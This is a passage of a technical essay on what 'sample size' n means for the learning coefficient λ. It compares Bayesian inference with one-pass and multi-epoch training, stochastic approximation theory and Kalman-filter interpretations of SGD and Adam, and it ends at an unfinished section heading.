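Discussions of the learning coefficient λ use n, or "sample size", for at least four different quantities. Two are properties of the training run, and whoever estimates λ chooses the other two.

| Quantity | What determines it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Examples seen during training | The training run | 5.93 trillion tokens for Olmo 3 7B |
| Examples in the set used to estimate λ | The person measuring | Any convenient sample of text |
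| The product nβ in the sampler | The person measuring | 10 for Pythia-6.9B |
| Examples that the weights still reflect | The training run, through the learning rate, curvature and weight decay | 199 in the averaging example |

In their estimator, Chen and Murfet define n as the "sample size used to define L_n". This sample must come from the same distribution as the training data, but it need not be otherwise related to it. Its size can even be nominal, because the sampler may use only part of the set. Chen and Murfet ran their sampler on Pythia-6.9B for 100 steps. If each batch held 32 contexts, a size chosen here for illustration, at most 3,200 contexts could have affected the sampler's path, however large the set (own calculation).

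Once L_n is close to L, the sampler's distribution depends on n and β only through their product. Setting nβ = 10 gives the loss the weight it would have in a Bayesian posterior after ten examples. Those examples are contexts if the loss is summed over the tokens of a context, and single tokens if it is averaged over them, as in most training code.

The theory's default is β = 1/log n, which would make nβ about 35 million for the 724 million training sequences of Olmo 3 7B. With the penalty γ = 300 that Chen and Murfet used, the curvature at which a direction contributes half of its maximum of ½ would drop from 30 to about 8 × 10⁻⁶ (own calculation). Two people could therefore use values of nβ that differ by a factor of millions and both claim to estimate the same network's learning coefficient.

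Chen and Murfet justify other temperatures by a theorem of Watanabe's for β = β₀/log n, where β₀ is a constant. Under that rule, nβ grows without limit as n grows. If nβ is instead held at 10, a larger measurement set reduces the noise in L_n, but the sampler still probes the loss at a tolerance of about 1/10 and never approaches the limit that defines λ (own calculation). One therefore cannot infer the amount of training from an estimate's n, or predict the network's error by putting that n into λ/n.

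### Does one pass make Bayes unnecessary?

Aitchison (2024), in *Why you don't overfit, and don't need Bayes if you only train for one epoch*, argues that one-pass training already achieves what Bayesian inference is meant to achieve. He starts with ordinary training on a fixed dataset, where a flexible enough network minimizes the empirical loss by giving each observed label a probability of one. The network then has no uncertainty at the training points, even where the true label is random, and Aitchison identifies this overconfidence with overfitting.

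A Bayesian avoids overfitting by minimizing the expected population loss under her posterior, since she does not know the true distribution. The predictor that achieves this is the Bayesian model average. One-pass training can minimize the population loss directly, because each batch loss is an unbiased estimate of it. Aitchison concludes that there is no good reason to expect Bayesian inference to improve on one-pass training in overfitting or calibration (how well stated probabilities match frequencies).

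The estimate is unbiased only if the new example is independent of the current weights, given the true distribution. A second epoch breaks this condition because the weights already depend on the repeated examples.

The argument shows that the two methods have the same objective, but not that they arrive at the same predictor after finitely many examples. Suppose a model gives heads the probability 1/(1 + e^(−a)), starts at a = 0 and sees three heads in a row. One pass of gradient descent leaves the probability of heads at 0.54 if the learning rate is 0.1, at 0.76 if it is 1, and at 0.99 if it is 10. A Bayesian with a uniform prior gives 0.80 (own calculation). Every gradient was an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the population loss, yet the learning rate determined the model's confidence. At the highest rate, the model was badly overconfident even though it never reused an example.

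Aitchison's claim that gradient descent finds a local optimum of the population loss requires a sufficiently small learning rate and, implicitly, enough data to reach that optimum. He also acknowledges in the abstract that the Bayesian average takes an expectation over "uncertainty induced by finite data", and the remaining difference lies in that uncertainty. As practical evidence, he notes that the pretrained GPT-4 was well calibrated. This supports his conclusion for one very large run, but it can't separate the effect of fresh data from the effect of having so much of it.

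*Equations of States in Statistical Learning for a Nonparametrizable and Regular Case* (2009) gives the expected losses in a regular model. At β = 1, the Bayesian average exceeds the minimum loss by d/(2n), while a single draw from the posterior exceeds it by d/(2n) + ν/n, where ν measures how much the posterior draws disagree. If the model can represent the truth, ν = d/2 and a single draw has twice the excess loss. Averaging would then reduce the loss by 0.025 nats per token at 20 tokens per parameter, and by about 0.0006 at the 850 of Olmo 3 7B (own calculation). These figures treat tokens as independent examples and assume equilibrium, which nobody has shown for either case. If they hold, they suggest that Aitchison is nearly right for heavily trained models, because the amount of data per parameter, rather than the use of each example only once, has made the posterior narrow.

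Averaging models' predictions can help even when the models don't overfit. Because the negative logarithm is convex, the loss of several models' averaged probabilities is never higher than the average of their individual losses. It is lower whenever the models assign different probabilities to the token that came next (own calculation). This also holds for one-pass models with different random starting points.

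Experiments with reused data show that the gain can be substantial. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) found that ensembles of independently trained language models approached a significantly lower loss than a single regularized model of any size. The best recipe, which combined ensembles with repeated data, regularization and larger models, needed 5.17 times less data than the baseline at 200 million tokens. *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining* (2026) found that the gap between the loss of an ensemble with E members and that of an infinite ensemble shrank roughly as 1/E, whether the members saw the data in the same order or in different orders. These ensembles are not samples from a posterior, and both papers train for several epochs, a setting where Aitchison also expects Bayesian methods to help. A similar test on data seen only once would bear more directly on his claim.

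### The Deep Bootstrap comparison

In an older paper, *The Deep Bootstrap Framework* (2020), Nakkiran, Neyshabur and Sedghi came closer to isolating the effect of reusing examples. They trained each image classifier twice with the same code, learning-rate schedule and number of steps. One copy went through 50,000 images 100 times, while the other saw 5 million different images once.

No real dataset of the right kind was large enough, so they generated 6 million small images with a diffusion model and labelled them with a classifier that was 98.5% accurate. Their main measure was the soft-error, which is one minus the probability the network gives to the correct label. They compared the two copies until the one trained on reused data misclassified only 1% of its training images.

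The copies' soft-errors stayed close even though one copy had seen a hundred times as many distinct images. Among 500 randomly chosen convolutional architectures, with 70,000 to 5.5 million parameters, the two soft-errors at the end of training were often within 3% of each other. A larger training set helped mainly by letting the network train longer before it ran out of errors to learn from. A second experiment, on telling hunting dogs from birds in real photographs, compared 120 epochs on 10,000 images with fewer than 8 epochs on 155,000. The larger set only approximates fresh data because its images were still repeated, though random cropping and flipping made the repeats less alike.

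These results fit poorly with an equilibrium picture. A Bayesian who counts the same n examples R times gets the Gibbs posterior with β = R, not the posterior for Rn examples. In a regular model that can represent the truth, the error of the Bayesian average is d/(2n) to leading order for any fixed β, so repeating the data does not reduce it at that order, while a hundred times as many distinct examples would reduce it a hundredfold (own calculation). In the classifiers, the number of steps mattered much more than the number of distinct images, because they were still limited by how fast they could optimize and had not yet learned all they could from their data.

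The agreement does not extend to test loss, the quantity to which λ/n refers, which diverged drastically between the two copies. Training to convergence on reused images made the weights grow and pushed the predicted probabilities towards zero and one, while the predictions of the copy trained on fresh images stayed less certain. This is the overconfidence that Aitchison attributes to reuse. Nakkiran and colleagues also constructed a linear regression with 1,000 dimensions and 20 training examples in which training on fresh data worked much better, so the small gap is an empirical finding about certain networks and tasks.

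### What a second look at the same text is worth

Experiments on repeated text measure how much a network fails to learn on its first pass. An exact Bayesian learner would gain nothing from seeing an example again. If a network gains almost as much from a repeated token as from a new one, it cannot have learned everything it could from the text on the first pass.

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with up to 9 billion parameters. A model with 8.7 billion parameters that went through 44 billion tokens four times ended with a validation loss only 0.5% higher than one that saw 178 billion distinct tokens once. They fitted a law in which U distinct tokens, each repeated r times after the first pass, are worth

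U + 15U(1 − e^(−r/15))

fresh tokens. Four epochs are then worth about 3.7 epochs of new data, and no amount of repetition is worth more than 16 (own calculation). Muennighoff and colleagues conclude that one-epoch models "significantly under-utilize their training data".

The constant 15 has not held up as universal. *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (2025) found that the number of useful repetitions grows with dataset size, both in a theory of linear regression and in language-model runs. *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, 2026) compared each repeated run with two measured baselines, one pass over the same text and one pass over an equal number of fresh tokens. Its main grid covers models of 23 to 361 million parameters, 5 to 300 training tokens per parameter and up to 16 epochs. A token in the second epoch was worth between 0.87 and 1.02 fresh tokens at every budget.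 By eight epochs, the average repeated token was worth about 0.65 fresh tokens at 300 tokens per parameter, but zero or less at 5 tokens per parameter.

Repetition can also increase the loss, which the 2023 law cannot represent. Chai and Xiong could compare some of their repeated runs with a single pass over the same text, and about a quarter of those runs ended with a higher loss. They found that the harm from repetition depends on the number of extra epochs divided by the number of distinct tokens per parameter, so repeating the same text harms a larger model more. With a billion distinct tokens, the best number of epochs fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion.

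The order of the text also affected the loss. With every count held equal, replaying each portion of the data several times in a row before moving to the next raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte. A Bayesian posterior for independent examples would be the same in either order, so the difference is direct evidence that the weights after one of these runs depend on more than which examples the network saw and how often.

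### How far current models train on one pass

Reports from 2026 describe different amounts of data repetition. *Loop the Loopies!* (2026) reports that the first stage of training the Loopie models ran for four epochs on about 570 billion distinct tokens. According to *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), the Laguna models trained on more than 30 trillion tokens from a pool of about 27 trillion distinct ones, or slightly more than one pass on average. Repetition varied widely within the pool, however, and the developers found that the most valuable subsets had been repeated too often in training the first of the two Laguna models.

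Uneven repetition is often deliberate. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) reports several epochs on the best and the synthetic tiers of its web data and none on the large medium-quality pools. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) lists sampling weights of 4 for the high-quality part of an English web corpus, 1 for the middle part, 0 for the lowest, and 8 for two smaller web collections. Olmo 3 trained for a single epoch, but its mix also contained the better documents more than once. These developers all publish their recipes, so their practice may not be typical of the largest commercial models.

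Even when no document repeats, the examples may not all come from the same distribution. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a switch from a more diverse data mix to a higher-quality one after about 15 trillion tokens, three quarters of the way through pretraining. Fine-tuning can also repeat examples many times. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) compared training Olmo 3 7B for many epochs on 200 worked solutions with training it for one epoch on larger sets, using the same number of steps. The repeated small set gave better reasoning scores and less forgetting. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) predicts that pretraining itself will move towards several epochs, because computing power is growing faster than the supply of text.

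Repetition also makes the first of the four meanings of n ambiguous. For Loopie's first stage, n could be the 570 billion distinct tokens or the 2.28 trillion tokens the optimizer processed. The choice barely affects log n, which is 27.1 or 28.5, but it changes λ/n by a factor of four (own calculation). Bayesian theory counts only the distinct tokens, but Muennighoff and colleagues found that four epochs improve a network nearly as much as if all the tokens had been new.

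## Theory: one-pass training as stochastic approximation

Stochastic approximation studies recursions that update an estimate using noisy observations of a function. It can describe one-pass training using only the current parameters, new examples and a sequence of step sizes, without a prior or a posterior.

### The Robbins–Monro recursion

*A Stochastic Approximation Method* (Robbins and Monro, 1951) gives a way to find where an unknown function takes a given value when every observation of it is noisy. One application is to find the dose at which a fraction α of subjects respond. The experimenter gives each subject the current dose and uses the result only once, to set the next dose. If the k-th subject responds, she lowers the dose by a_k(1 − α), and otherwise she raises it by a_kα.

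Stochastic gradient descent applies the same recursion to the slope of the loss, with zero as the target value:

w_(k+1) = w_k − η_k g_k

Here g_k is the gradient on the k-th batch. In one-pass training it equals the gradient of the population loss L at w_k plus an error ξ_k that averages to zero. The classical conditions on the step sizes are

Σ η_k = ∞ and Σ η_k² < ∞

The first condition lets w travel any distance. In a direction with curvature h and no noise, each step multiplies the distance to the minimum by 1 − η_k h, so the starting distance shrinks by a factor of about exp(−h Σ η_k). If the sum were finite, some of that distance would always remain. The second condition limits the noise. If each ξ_k has variance σ², the noise adds at most σ² Σ η_k² to the variance of w in a direction with positive curvature, provided no step overshoots the minimum by more than the distance it started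 from. When this sum is finite, the variance still to be added tends to zero and w can converge (own calculation). Steps of 1/k meet both conditions, while constant steps meet only the first and steps of 1/k² only the second.

Robbins and Monro proved that the expected squared error goes to zero from any starting point. They assumed bounded observations and a function that never decreases and has a positive slope at the root. If the function is the derivative of a one-dimensional loss, the loss must be convex with positive curvature at its minimum, which excludes w⁴.

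Convergence in the limit can still be extremely slow. With a learning rate of 1/k at step k, the rates over Olmo 3 7B's 1.41 million training steps would add up to only 14.7, and a direction with curvature 0.01 would keep 86% of its starting distance from the minimum (own calculation). *The Proximal Robbins-Monro Method* (2015) notes that small learning rates can make the recursion very slow and large ones can make it diverge.

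### The ODE method

The ODE method replaces the noisy recursion with an ordinary differential equation. Benaïm credits it to the control theorist Lennart Ljung (1977) and to Kushner and Clark (1978). An earlier version of Ljung's paper, *Analysis of Recursive Stochastic Algorithms* (1976), gives a heuristic argument before the theorems.

The argument measures training by the sum of the step sizes, t_k = η_1 + … + η_k, instead of the number of steps. Take a stretch of s steps of nearly equal size η, so that it covers a short interval Δ = sη of this training time. Because w barely moves during the stretch, every batch gradient is close to ∇L(w) plus an independent error. The gradients together move w by −Δ∇L(w). The errors partly cancel, and their sum has a typical size of ησ√s, which equals σ√(ηΔ). If η shrinks while Δ stays fixed, the movement due to the gradient stays the same and the movement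 due to noise vanishes. What remains is

w(t + Δ) ≈ w(t) − Δ∇L(w(t))

which is the standard way to solve dw/dt = −∇L(w) numerically. This equation is the gradient flow of the population loss.

Ljung's theorem makes the approximation precise along a stable solution of the differential equation. If the flow starts from the recursion's position at a late step, the probability that the two ever differ by more than a chosen amount goes to zero as that step gets later. Ljung requires only that some power of the step sizes have a finite sum, whereas the classical condition requires this of their squares. Steps of k^(−a) therefore qualify for any a between 0 and 1, while the classical condition requires a above ½. However, Ljung assumes more regularity of the noise.

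A weaker form of shadowing needs no stable solution. *Dynamics of stochastic approximation algorithms* (Benaïm, 1999) restarts the flow from the current w and compares its path with the training path over a fixed interval of training time. The largest gap between them goes to zero as training goes on. The method applies to a long run only in this weaker sense, because small early deviations can still send w to a different minimum from the one that the flow reaches from the original starting point.

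### What the limit theorems give for non-convex losses

For a non-convex loss whose critical points are isolated, Ljung proves that, with probability one, w either converges to a local minimum or diverges to infinity. The result requires noise that acts in every direction, because such noise pushes w off saddle points.

Neural networks violate both assumptions. Because of the rescaling symmetry of rectified-linear units, minima and saddles usually form continuous families. The loss on each example is constant along such a family, so the noise has no component in that direction (own calculation). Parameters can also escape to infinity, as in the earlier toy case where y always follows x and gradient descent increases the parameter a forever.

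One way to prevent escape is to keep each parameter within fixed limits. Borowski and Miasojedow (2025), in *Convergence of projected stochastic approximation algorithm*, prove that the recursion then converges to stationary points of a differential equation restricted to the same limits. Such a point can lie on the boundary, where the gradient of L need not be zero. *Asymptotic study of stochastic adaptive algorithm in non-convex landscape* (2020) proves convergence to a critical point for an optimizer that keeps adaptive quantities alongside the parameters. Neither theorem guarantees convergence to a global minimum.

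Ljung's example of an automatic classifier shows that a few runs can be misleading. The classifier divides incoming signals into two classes by comparing each with a threshold, which it updates using its own decisions. When one class makes up only 1% of the signals, the differential equation has two stable points, one of which gives a bad threshold. Ljung needed several attempts before a simulation reached the bad threshold, and he remarks that simulation alone might have suggested that the classifier always converges to the good one.

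### Constant steps

With a constant learning rate η, w follows the flow over any fixed interval of training time if η is small enough, but the noise persists. In a flat direction, it moves w by about σ√(ηt) in time t. In a direction with curvature h, the deviation stops growing after about 1/(ηh) steps and then fluctuates with variance ησ²/(2h). This fluctuation adds ησ²/4 to the loss per direction, whatever the curvature (own calculation). The excess loss in the averaging example, with η = 0.01 and unit variance, therefore levelled off near 0.0025. Whether real networks reach such a steady state has to be measured.

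In a direction with curvature −h, deviations grow by a factor of exp(ht) over time t. With h = 0.1 and t = 233, roughly the training time of Olmo 3 7B, that factor is about 10¹⁰ (own calculation). Two runs can therefore end far apart even if both follow the gradient flow closely over short intervals.

### The conditions and a real schedule

The Robbins–Monro conditions are no use for distinguishing good finite schedules from bad ones, because both sums are finite whenever training stops. Changing any finite number of steps leaves the conditions intact, so the limit theorems apply with or without warm-up and cannot explain why lowering the learning rate near the end of a run helps.

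If the learning rate of Olmo 3 7B followed a plain cosine from 3 × 10⁻⁴ to 3 × 10⁻⁵ over 1.41 million steps, Σ η_k would be about 233 and Σ η_k² about 0.051. The 2,000 warm-up steps contribute only 0.3 to the first sum. Under plain gradient descent, the distance to the minimum along any direction with curvature below about 0.004 would still be more than a third of its starting value at the end of training (own calculation). The figures for AdamW would differ, but the calculation shows how a long run can end before some directions have converged.

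Comparing runs of different lengths gives a finite-budget counterpart of the conditions. Suppose the learning rate in a run of T steps starts at c/√T and decays linearly to zero. The learning rates over the run sum to about c√T/2, which grows without limit as the budget grows, while their squares sum to about c²/3 for every budget (own calculation).

### Results for a finite budget

Bounds for convex losses use the same two sums. Bu, Xu and Mao (2026), in *Convex Dominance in Deep Learning I*, start from the squared distance between w_k and a minimum w*. A step changes its expected value by at most −2η_k(L(w_k) − L(w*)) + η_k²K², where K² bounds the expected squared length of a batch gradient. Adding up all the steps, and using the fact that a squared distance cannot be negative, gives

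E[L(w̄)] − L(w*) ≤ D²/(2 Σ η_k) + K² Σ η_k²/(2 Σ η_k)

Here D is the starting distance and w̄ is the average of the parameters over the run, weighted by step size. The first term shrinks with more training time, and the second measures the effect of noise. The best constant learning rate is D/(K√T), which gives a bound of DK/√T.

Developers normally use the final parameters, not an average. *The Surprising Agreement Between Convex Optimization Theory and Learning-Rate Scheduling* (Schaipp, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) studies a bound for the last step that holds for any schedule. With the best learning rate for each schedule, the bound at 1.41 million steps, in units of DK/√T, is about 4.0 for a constant rate, 2.2 if the rate falls linearly over the last fifth of the run, 2.1 for a cosine and 2.0 for linear decay throughout (own calculation from the formulas of both papers). Lowering the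 rate removes a factor that grows with the logarithm of T. *Scaling and Transferability of Annealing Strategies in Large Language Model Training* (2025) cites this theory as a reason for using linear decay.

Schaipp and colleagues let the comparison point in the last-step bound be any parameter vector, so if the loss is convex, the bound holds even when L has no minimum at any finite w. In this respect, the bound suits unfinished training better than the free energy formula does.

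The bound has much the same shape as the validation loss of a 210-million-parameter Llama-type model, including the sudden fall when the learning rate starts to drop, even though language-model losses are not convex and AdamW isn't the optimizer in the theorem. Schaipp and colleagues set D and K to 1, so only the shapes of the curves can be compared, not their sizes. They also used the bound to choose learning rates for extending the training of models with 124 and 210 million parameters, which worked noticeably better than keeping the old rate. This improvement is stronger evidence than the match with loss curves they already had.

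Bu and colleagues fit the constants as unknowns and explicitly stop interpreting them as a distance and a gradient size. They fitted the formula on half the steps of a run and predicted the other half. It explained at least 95% of the variance for an image classifier and GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, trained with several optimizers and schedules. Schedules in which the learning rate drops or oscillates are better tests, because a smooth falling curve is easy to fit, and the loss followed the learning rate in those schedules too. They also report extrapolating across an 80-fold range of training lengths and a 70-fold range of model sizes. However, they fix the best peak learning rate to fall as T^(−0.5), whereas the earlier studies they list found exponents from 0.125 to 0.70, or no dependence on T.

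These results support using the bound to choose a schedule and predict its effect on the loss. They do not show that a network's loss is convex, and a learning coefficient cannot be inferred from the fitted constants.

### Where averaging recovers the Bayesian rate

The convex bound falls as 1/√T because it must cover losses with sharp corners. Near a minimum with positive curvature in every direction, stochastic gradient descent can reach the faster rate of 1/n. With one example per step and a step size of c/k at step k, it reaches this rate only if c suits the curvature h. In a well-specified model with one parameter, the excess loss is 1/(2n) when ch = 1, as in the earlier averaging example, and about 2.6/n when ch = 10. When ch is below ½, it falls more slowly than 1/n (own calculation). *On a Stochastic Approximation Method* (Chung, 1954) showed how to choose steps that give the right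 order of error. A network's curvature varies with direction, so no single c suits every direction.

Averaging the parameters over the run avoids this problem. *Fast Compute for ML Optimization* (2026) credits Polyak and Juditsky with proving in 1992 that averaging achieves the optimal rate of 1/T. The constant follows from a short calculation for a quadratic loss with Hessian H and a constant learning rate η (own calculation). Each step is

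w_(k+1) = w_k − η(H(w_k − w*) + ξ_k)

Summing over n steps and dividing by ηn gives

w̄ − w* = −H⁻¹ξ̄ + H⁻¹(w_0 − w_n)/(ηn)

where w̄ is now the plain average and ξ̄ is the average error. The learning rate has dropped out of the first term. If C is the covariance of a single example's gradient error, ξ̄ has covariance C/n, and the expected excess loss is tr(H⁻¹C)/(2n) to leading order. When the model can represent the truth and the loss is the negative log-probability, C equals H at the minimum. The trace is then d, and the excess loss is d/(2n). This is λ/n for a regular model, so one pass of averaged gradient descent matches the Bayesian rate without computing a posterior.

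The agreement depends on the model being well specified. Suppose a model assumes examples have variance 1 around an unknown mean, but their true variance is 4. Averaged gradient descent then exceeds the minimum loss by 2/n, while the Bayesian average exceeds it by 1/(2n) (own calculation). The Bayesian average does better because averaging over possible means widens the predicted distribution, which partly corrects for the assumed variance being too small.

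Averaging also removes the effect of the starting point only gradually. In a direction with curvature h and starting distance D, the second term adds about D²/(2η²hn²) to the loss. With D = h = 1 and η = 3 × 10⁻⁴, this falls below the sampling error of 1/(2n) only after about 11 million steps (own calculation). Averaging only the later part of a run helps if w has already settled in that direction. The calculation also keeps d fixed as n grows; solvable models cover the case where both grow together.

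### Where the two theories part

For the singular loss w⁴, the gradient flow is dw/dt = −4w³. Then 1/w² grows at a constant rate of 8, so w² approaches 1/(8t) and the loss approaches 1/(64t²). The Bayesian formula, with λ = ¼, gives 1/(4n). The table extends the comparison to two neighbouring powers (own calculation).

| Excess loss near the minimum | Gradient flow after training time t | Bayesian prediction after n examples |
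|---|---|---|
| w² | proportional to exp(−4t) | 1/(2n) |
| w⁴ | about 1/(64t²) | 1/(4n) |
| w⁶ | about 1/(118t^1.5) | 1/(6n) |

A flatter minimum lowers the error of Bayesian prediction, because more parameter values predict almost equally well, but it slows gradient flow, because the slope shrinks faster as w approaches the minimum.

With a learning rate of 0.01 and one example per step, t = 0.01n, and the flow's loss on w⁴ drops below the Bayesian error of 1/(4n) after 625 examples. At a million examples, the flow's loss is 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ and the Bayesian error is 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ (own calculation). The flow follows the exact gradient of the population loss, which can't be computed from a finite sample, so its loss comes only from w not having reached the minimum, while the Bayesian error is entirely sampling error. The comparison therefore doesn't show that gradient descent extracts more from each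 example.

Adding the missing noise does not turn one rate into the other. One example is a model that predicts examples with variance 1 around a mean of √2w², when the true mean is zero. Its excess loss is exactly w⁴. The gradient noise is proportional to w, so it vanishes at the minimum, and each step multiplies w by a random factor that typically shrinks it slightly. After a million examples at a learning rate of 0.01, almost every run has |w| below e^(−300), which puts its excess loss far below the Bayesian error. If the true mean is 0.1 instead, the minima are regular and the noise persists there. The same learner levels off at an excess loss of about 0.0013, while the Bayesian error after a million examples is 5 × 10⁻⁷ (own calculation). The Bayesian error doubles from 1/(4n) to 1/(2n) between the two cases, whereas the error of this one-pass learner depends mainly on its learning rate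 and on whether the noise vanishes at the minimum.

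## Theory: gradient descent as approximate Bayesian filtering

Bayesian filtering lies between exact Bayesian inference and stochastic approximation. The learner keeps a Gaussian belief about the weights and updates its mean and covariance after each example. The method doesn't assume equilibrium, so the belief may still depend on the starting point.

### The update

The standard filter is the Kalman filter, which engineers use to track things they can't observe directly, such as the position of a spacecraft. Here the hidden quantity is w. If the current belief has mean μ and covariance P, its negative log-density is ½(w − μ)ᵀP⁻¹(w − μ) plus a constant. Bayes' rule multiplies the belief by the probability of the new example, which adds the example's loss to this expression. To second order around μ, that loss is a constant plus

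gᵀ(w − μ) + ½(w − μ)ᵀH(w − μ)

where g and H are the gradient and Hessian for the new example alone. The sum is again quadratic, so the new belief is Gaussian too. Its curvature and the position of its minimum give the update:

P_new⁻¹ = P⁻¹ + H

μ_new = μ − P_new g

Each new example adds the curvature of its loss to the inverse covariance P⁻¹, called the precision. The mean takes a gradient step in which the covariance P replaces the learning rate η. Steps are therefore larger in directions where the variance is still large and smaller where earlier examples have reduced it.

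The update is exact for a linear model with Gaussian noise, but for a network the quadratic expansion is accurate only near μ. The Hessian H for one example can also have negative curvature, which might make a variance negative. Filters avoid this by replacing H with the example's Fisher information, the average of ggᵀ over outcomes drawn from the model's own prediction.

### A fixed target and a moving one

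In the earlier averaging example, with a fixed unknown mean and unit variance, each observation has curvature 1, so the precision after n examples is n plus the prior precision. With a very wide prior, the gain (the factor that multiplies the gradient) is 1/n, the same Robbins–Monro step as before.

Now suppose that the target moves between examples by a random amount with variance q. The variance of the belief grows from P to P + q before each update, so 1/P_new = 1/(P + q) + 1. The gain stops changing when P² + qP = q, which gives P ≈ 0.095 for q = 0.01 (own calculation).

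| Observation | Gain, fixed target | Gain, drifting target |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 1 |
| 10th | 0.1 | 0.126 |
| 30th | 0.033 | 0.0956 |
| 1,000th | 0.001 | 0.0951 |
| 1,000,000th | 0.000001 | 0.0951 |

The belief about the drifting target stays as wide as a posterior from 10.5 observations of a fixed target, however long the stream runs. The expected excess loss on the next observation levels off near 0.053 instead of falling as 1/(2n) (own calculation). In this sense, the effective sample size can stop growing while examples keep arriving.

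A constant learning rate doesn't show that anything is drifting, however. Every constant gain η between 0 and 1 is optimal for a drift of q = η²/(1 − η). In the averaging example with η held at 0.01, the target never moved. Interpreted as a filter, that learner has a belief variance of 0.01, but its actual error variance is about 0.005 (own calculation). One can thus describe an optimizer as a filter even when the implied belief is wrong, and only comparing that belief with the actual errors would reveal this.

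### Natural gradient descent as a filter

*Online Natural Gradient as a Kalman Filter* (Ollivier, 2017) proves an exact correspondence between online natural gradient descent and the extended Kalman filter for networks. Natural gradient descent multiplies each gradient by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix, which makes learning insensitive to the units of the parameters. The online version keeps a running average of the Fisher matrices from successive examples. The extended Kalman filter, which linearizes the model around the current mean, keeps their sum as its precision matrix. An average times a count is a sum, so the two methods take the same steps if the learning rate is 1/(t + 1) at example t and the initial matrices match.

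Ollivier proves that the two algorithms are identical at every step, not only in the limit, for any network whose outputs follow an exponential family. This includes networks that predict probabilities over a set of categories, such as possible next tokens. Neither algorithm computes the exact posterior of a nonlinear model. *The Extended Kalman Filter is a Natural Gradient Descent in Trajectory Space* (2019) relates the filter to natural gradients when the hidden state also changes over time.

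Other learning rates correspond to forgetting. With a constant rate η, the filter multiplies the log-probabilities of all earlier examples by 1 − η before adding a new one, so the weights on the examples add up to 1/η. At η = 3 × 10⁻⁴, the belief is based on the equivalent of about 3,300 examples (own calculation). The filter's memory is equally long in every direction in parameter space, while under plain gradient descent it depends on the curvature. The filter forgets its prior at the same rate. Ollivier shows that preserving the prior requires an extra term that pulls the parameters towards the prior's mean, which is a form of weight decay.

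Learning-rate schedules that end at zero fit this interpretation badly. In Ollivier's formula, the factor on the earlier examples is η_(t−1)/η_t − η_(t−1). If the learning rate η stays at 3 × 10⁻⁴ and then falls linearly to zero over 10,000 steps, the factor exceeds 1 for about the last 5,800 steps (own calculation). The filter would have to increase the weight of old examples as new ones arrive, which no drift in the target could justify.

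The full filter is also far too large for a language model. For 7 billion parameters, P has about 4.9 × 10¹⁹ entries (own calculation), so practical optimizers must simplify the filter.

### From the filter to SGD and Adam

Khan and Rue (2021), in *The Bayesian Learning Rule*, derive many optimizers from one objective. They look for the distribution over w that minimizes its expected total loss on a dataset plus its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the prior. If any distribution is allowed, the answer is the posterior. If only a restricted family is allowed, natural gradient steps on the family's own parameters lead to different algorithms. For Gaussians with a free covariance, the steps are

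P⁻¹ ← (1 − ρ)P⁻¹ + ρE[H]

μ ← μ − ρP E[g]

where ρ is a step size, E averages over the current belief, P on the second line is the updated covariance, and g and H now belong to the whole objective, including the prior. Each of the following optimizers needs further simplifications.

| Optimizer | Covariance of the Gaussian | Further approximations |
|---|---|---|
| Newton's method | Full, learned | Derivatives at the mean instead of averages over the belief; ρ = 1 |
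| Stochastic gradient descent | Fixed | Derivatives at the mean; mini-batches |
| Adam | Diagonal, learned | Derivatives at the mean; mini-batches; approximate curvature; a square root; slowly changing scales |

In the version for stochastic gradient descent, the covariance is fixed by assumption, so the belief does not reflect how many examples have arrived. When the covariance is learned, the precision is a moving average, whereas the Kalman filter's is a running sum. The moving average settles at the curvature of a fixed dataset, and only where the expected gradient is zero. This account therefore assumes that optimization has converged, which suits unfinished training no better than assuming that a sampler has reached equilibrium. Khan and Rue explicitly do not claim that these algorithms work well because of their Bayesian derivation.

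Adam, from which AdamW derives, divides each gradient by the root mean square of recent gradients. The square root is hard to obtain from Bayes' rule. A filter that forgets a constant fraction f of its precision at each step settles at a variance of f/h in a direction with curvature h. If the mean squared gradient ⟨g²⟩ is used in place of h, the filter divides the gradient by ⟨g²⟩ rather than by its square root.

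In *Bayesian filtering unifies adaptive and non-adaptive neural network optimization methods*, published several years before his argument about one epoch, Aitchison (2018) derives the square root in Adam's denominator by assuming that the optimal weights drift during training. If the curvature is h and drift adds variance q at each step, the steady-state posterior variance P satisfies P² + qP = q/h, so P ≈ √q/√h when q is small. Replacing h with ⟨g²⟩ gives Adam's step, with √q as the learning rate.

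In Aitchison's account, the drift comes from training rather than from the data. The best value of each weight depends on the current values of the others, so it moves as training changes them. A belief with a separate variance for each weight cannot represent this dependence, so Aitchison models the movement as a random walk with a pull towards zero, which also produces AdamW's form of weight decay. When gradients are small, the gain becomes constant and the method behaves like ordinary stochastic gradient descent.

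On this interpretation, different weights have different effective sample sizes. In the Adam limit, with a learning rate of 0.001, the filter's memory is about 1,000 steps for a weight whose root-mean-square gradient is 1, and about 100,000 steps for one whose gradient is 0.01 (own calculation). However, Aitchison derived the drift from a learning rate that already worked well for Adam, so these memory lengths reflect a tuned setting rather than measured drift.

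Squared gradients are also a doubtful estimate of curvature before convergence. They match the curvature on average at the optimum of a model that fits the data. Away from the optimum, the average gradient is not zero, and its square inflates the estimate. Suppose that the 4 million tokens in one of Olmo 3 7B's batches were independent examples, each with curvature 1. An average gradient of only 0.0005 per token would then double the curvature estimated from the batch's squared gradient (own calculation). The belief about a weight would become narrower because the weight was still away from its optimum.

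Aitchison tested the resulting optimizer, AdaBayes, on the CIFAR image datasets. With a residual network on CIFAR-10, its lowest test error was 4.84%, compared with 5.08% for AdamW and 5.17% for stochastic gradient descent. On CIFAR-100, the lowest errors were 22.92%, 24.85% and 22.71%, respectively. He concludes only that the method is comparable to other adaptive optimizers, and that ordinary stochastic gradient descent often beats all of them. The networks saw the same images for more than 200 epochs, so the results don't test one-pass learning or the accuracy of the belief.

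### What a diagonal covariance loses

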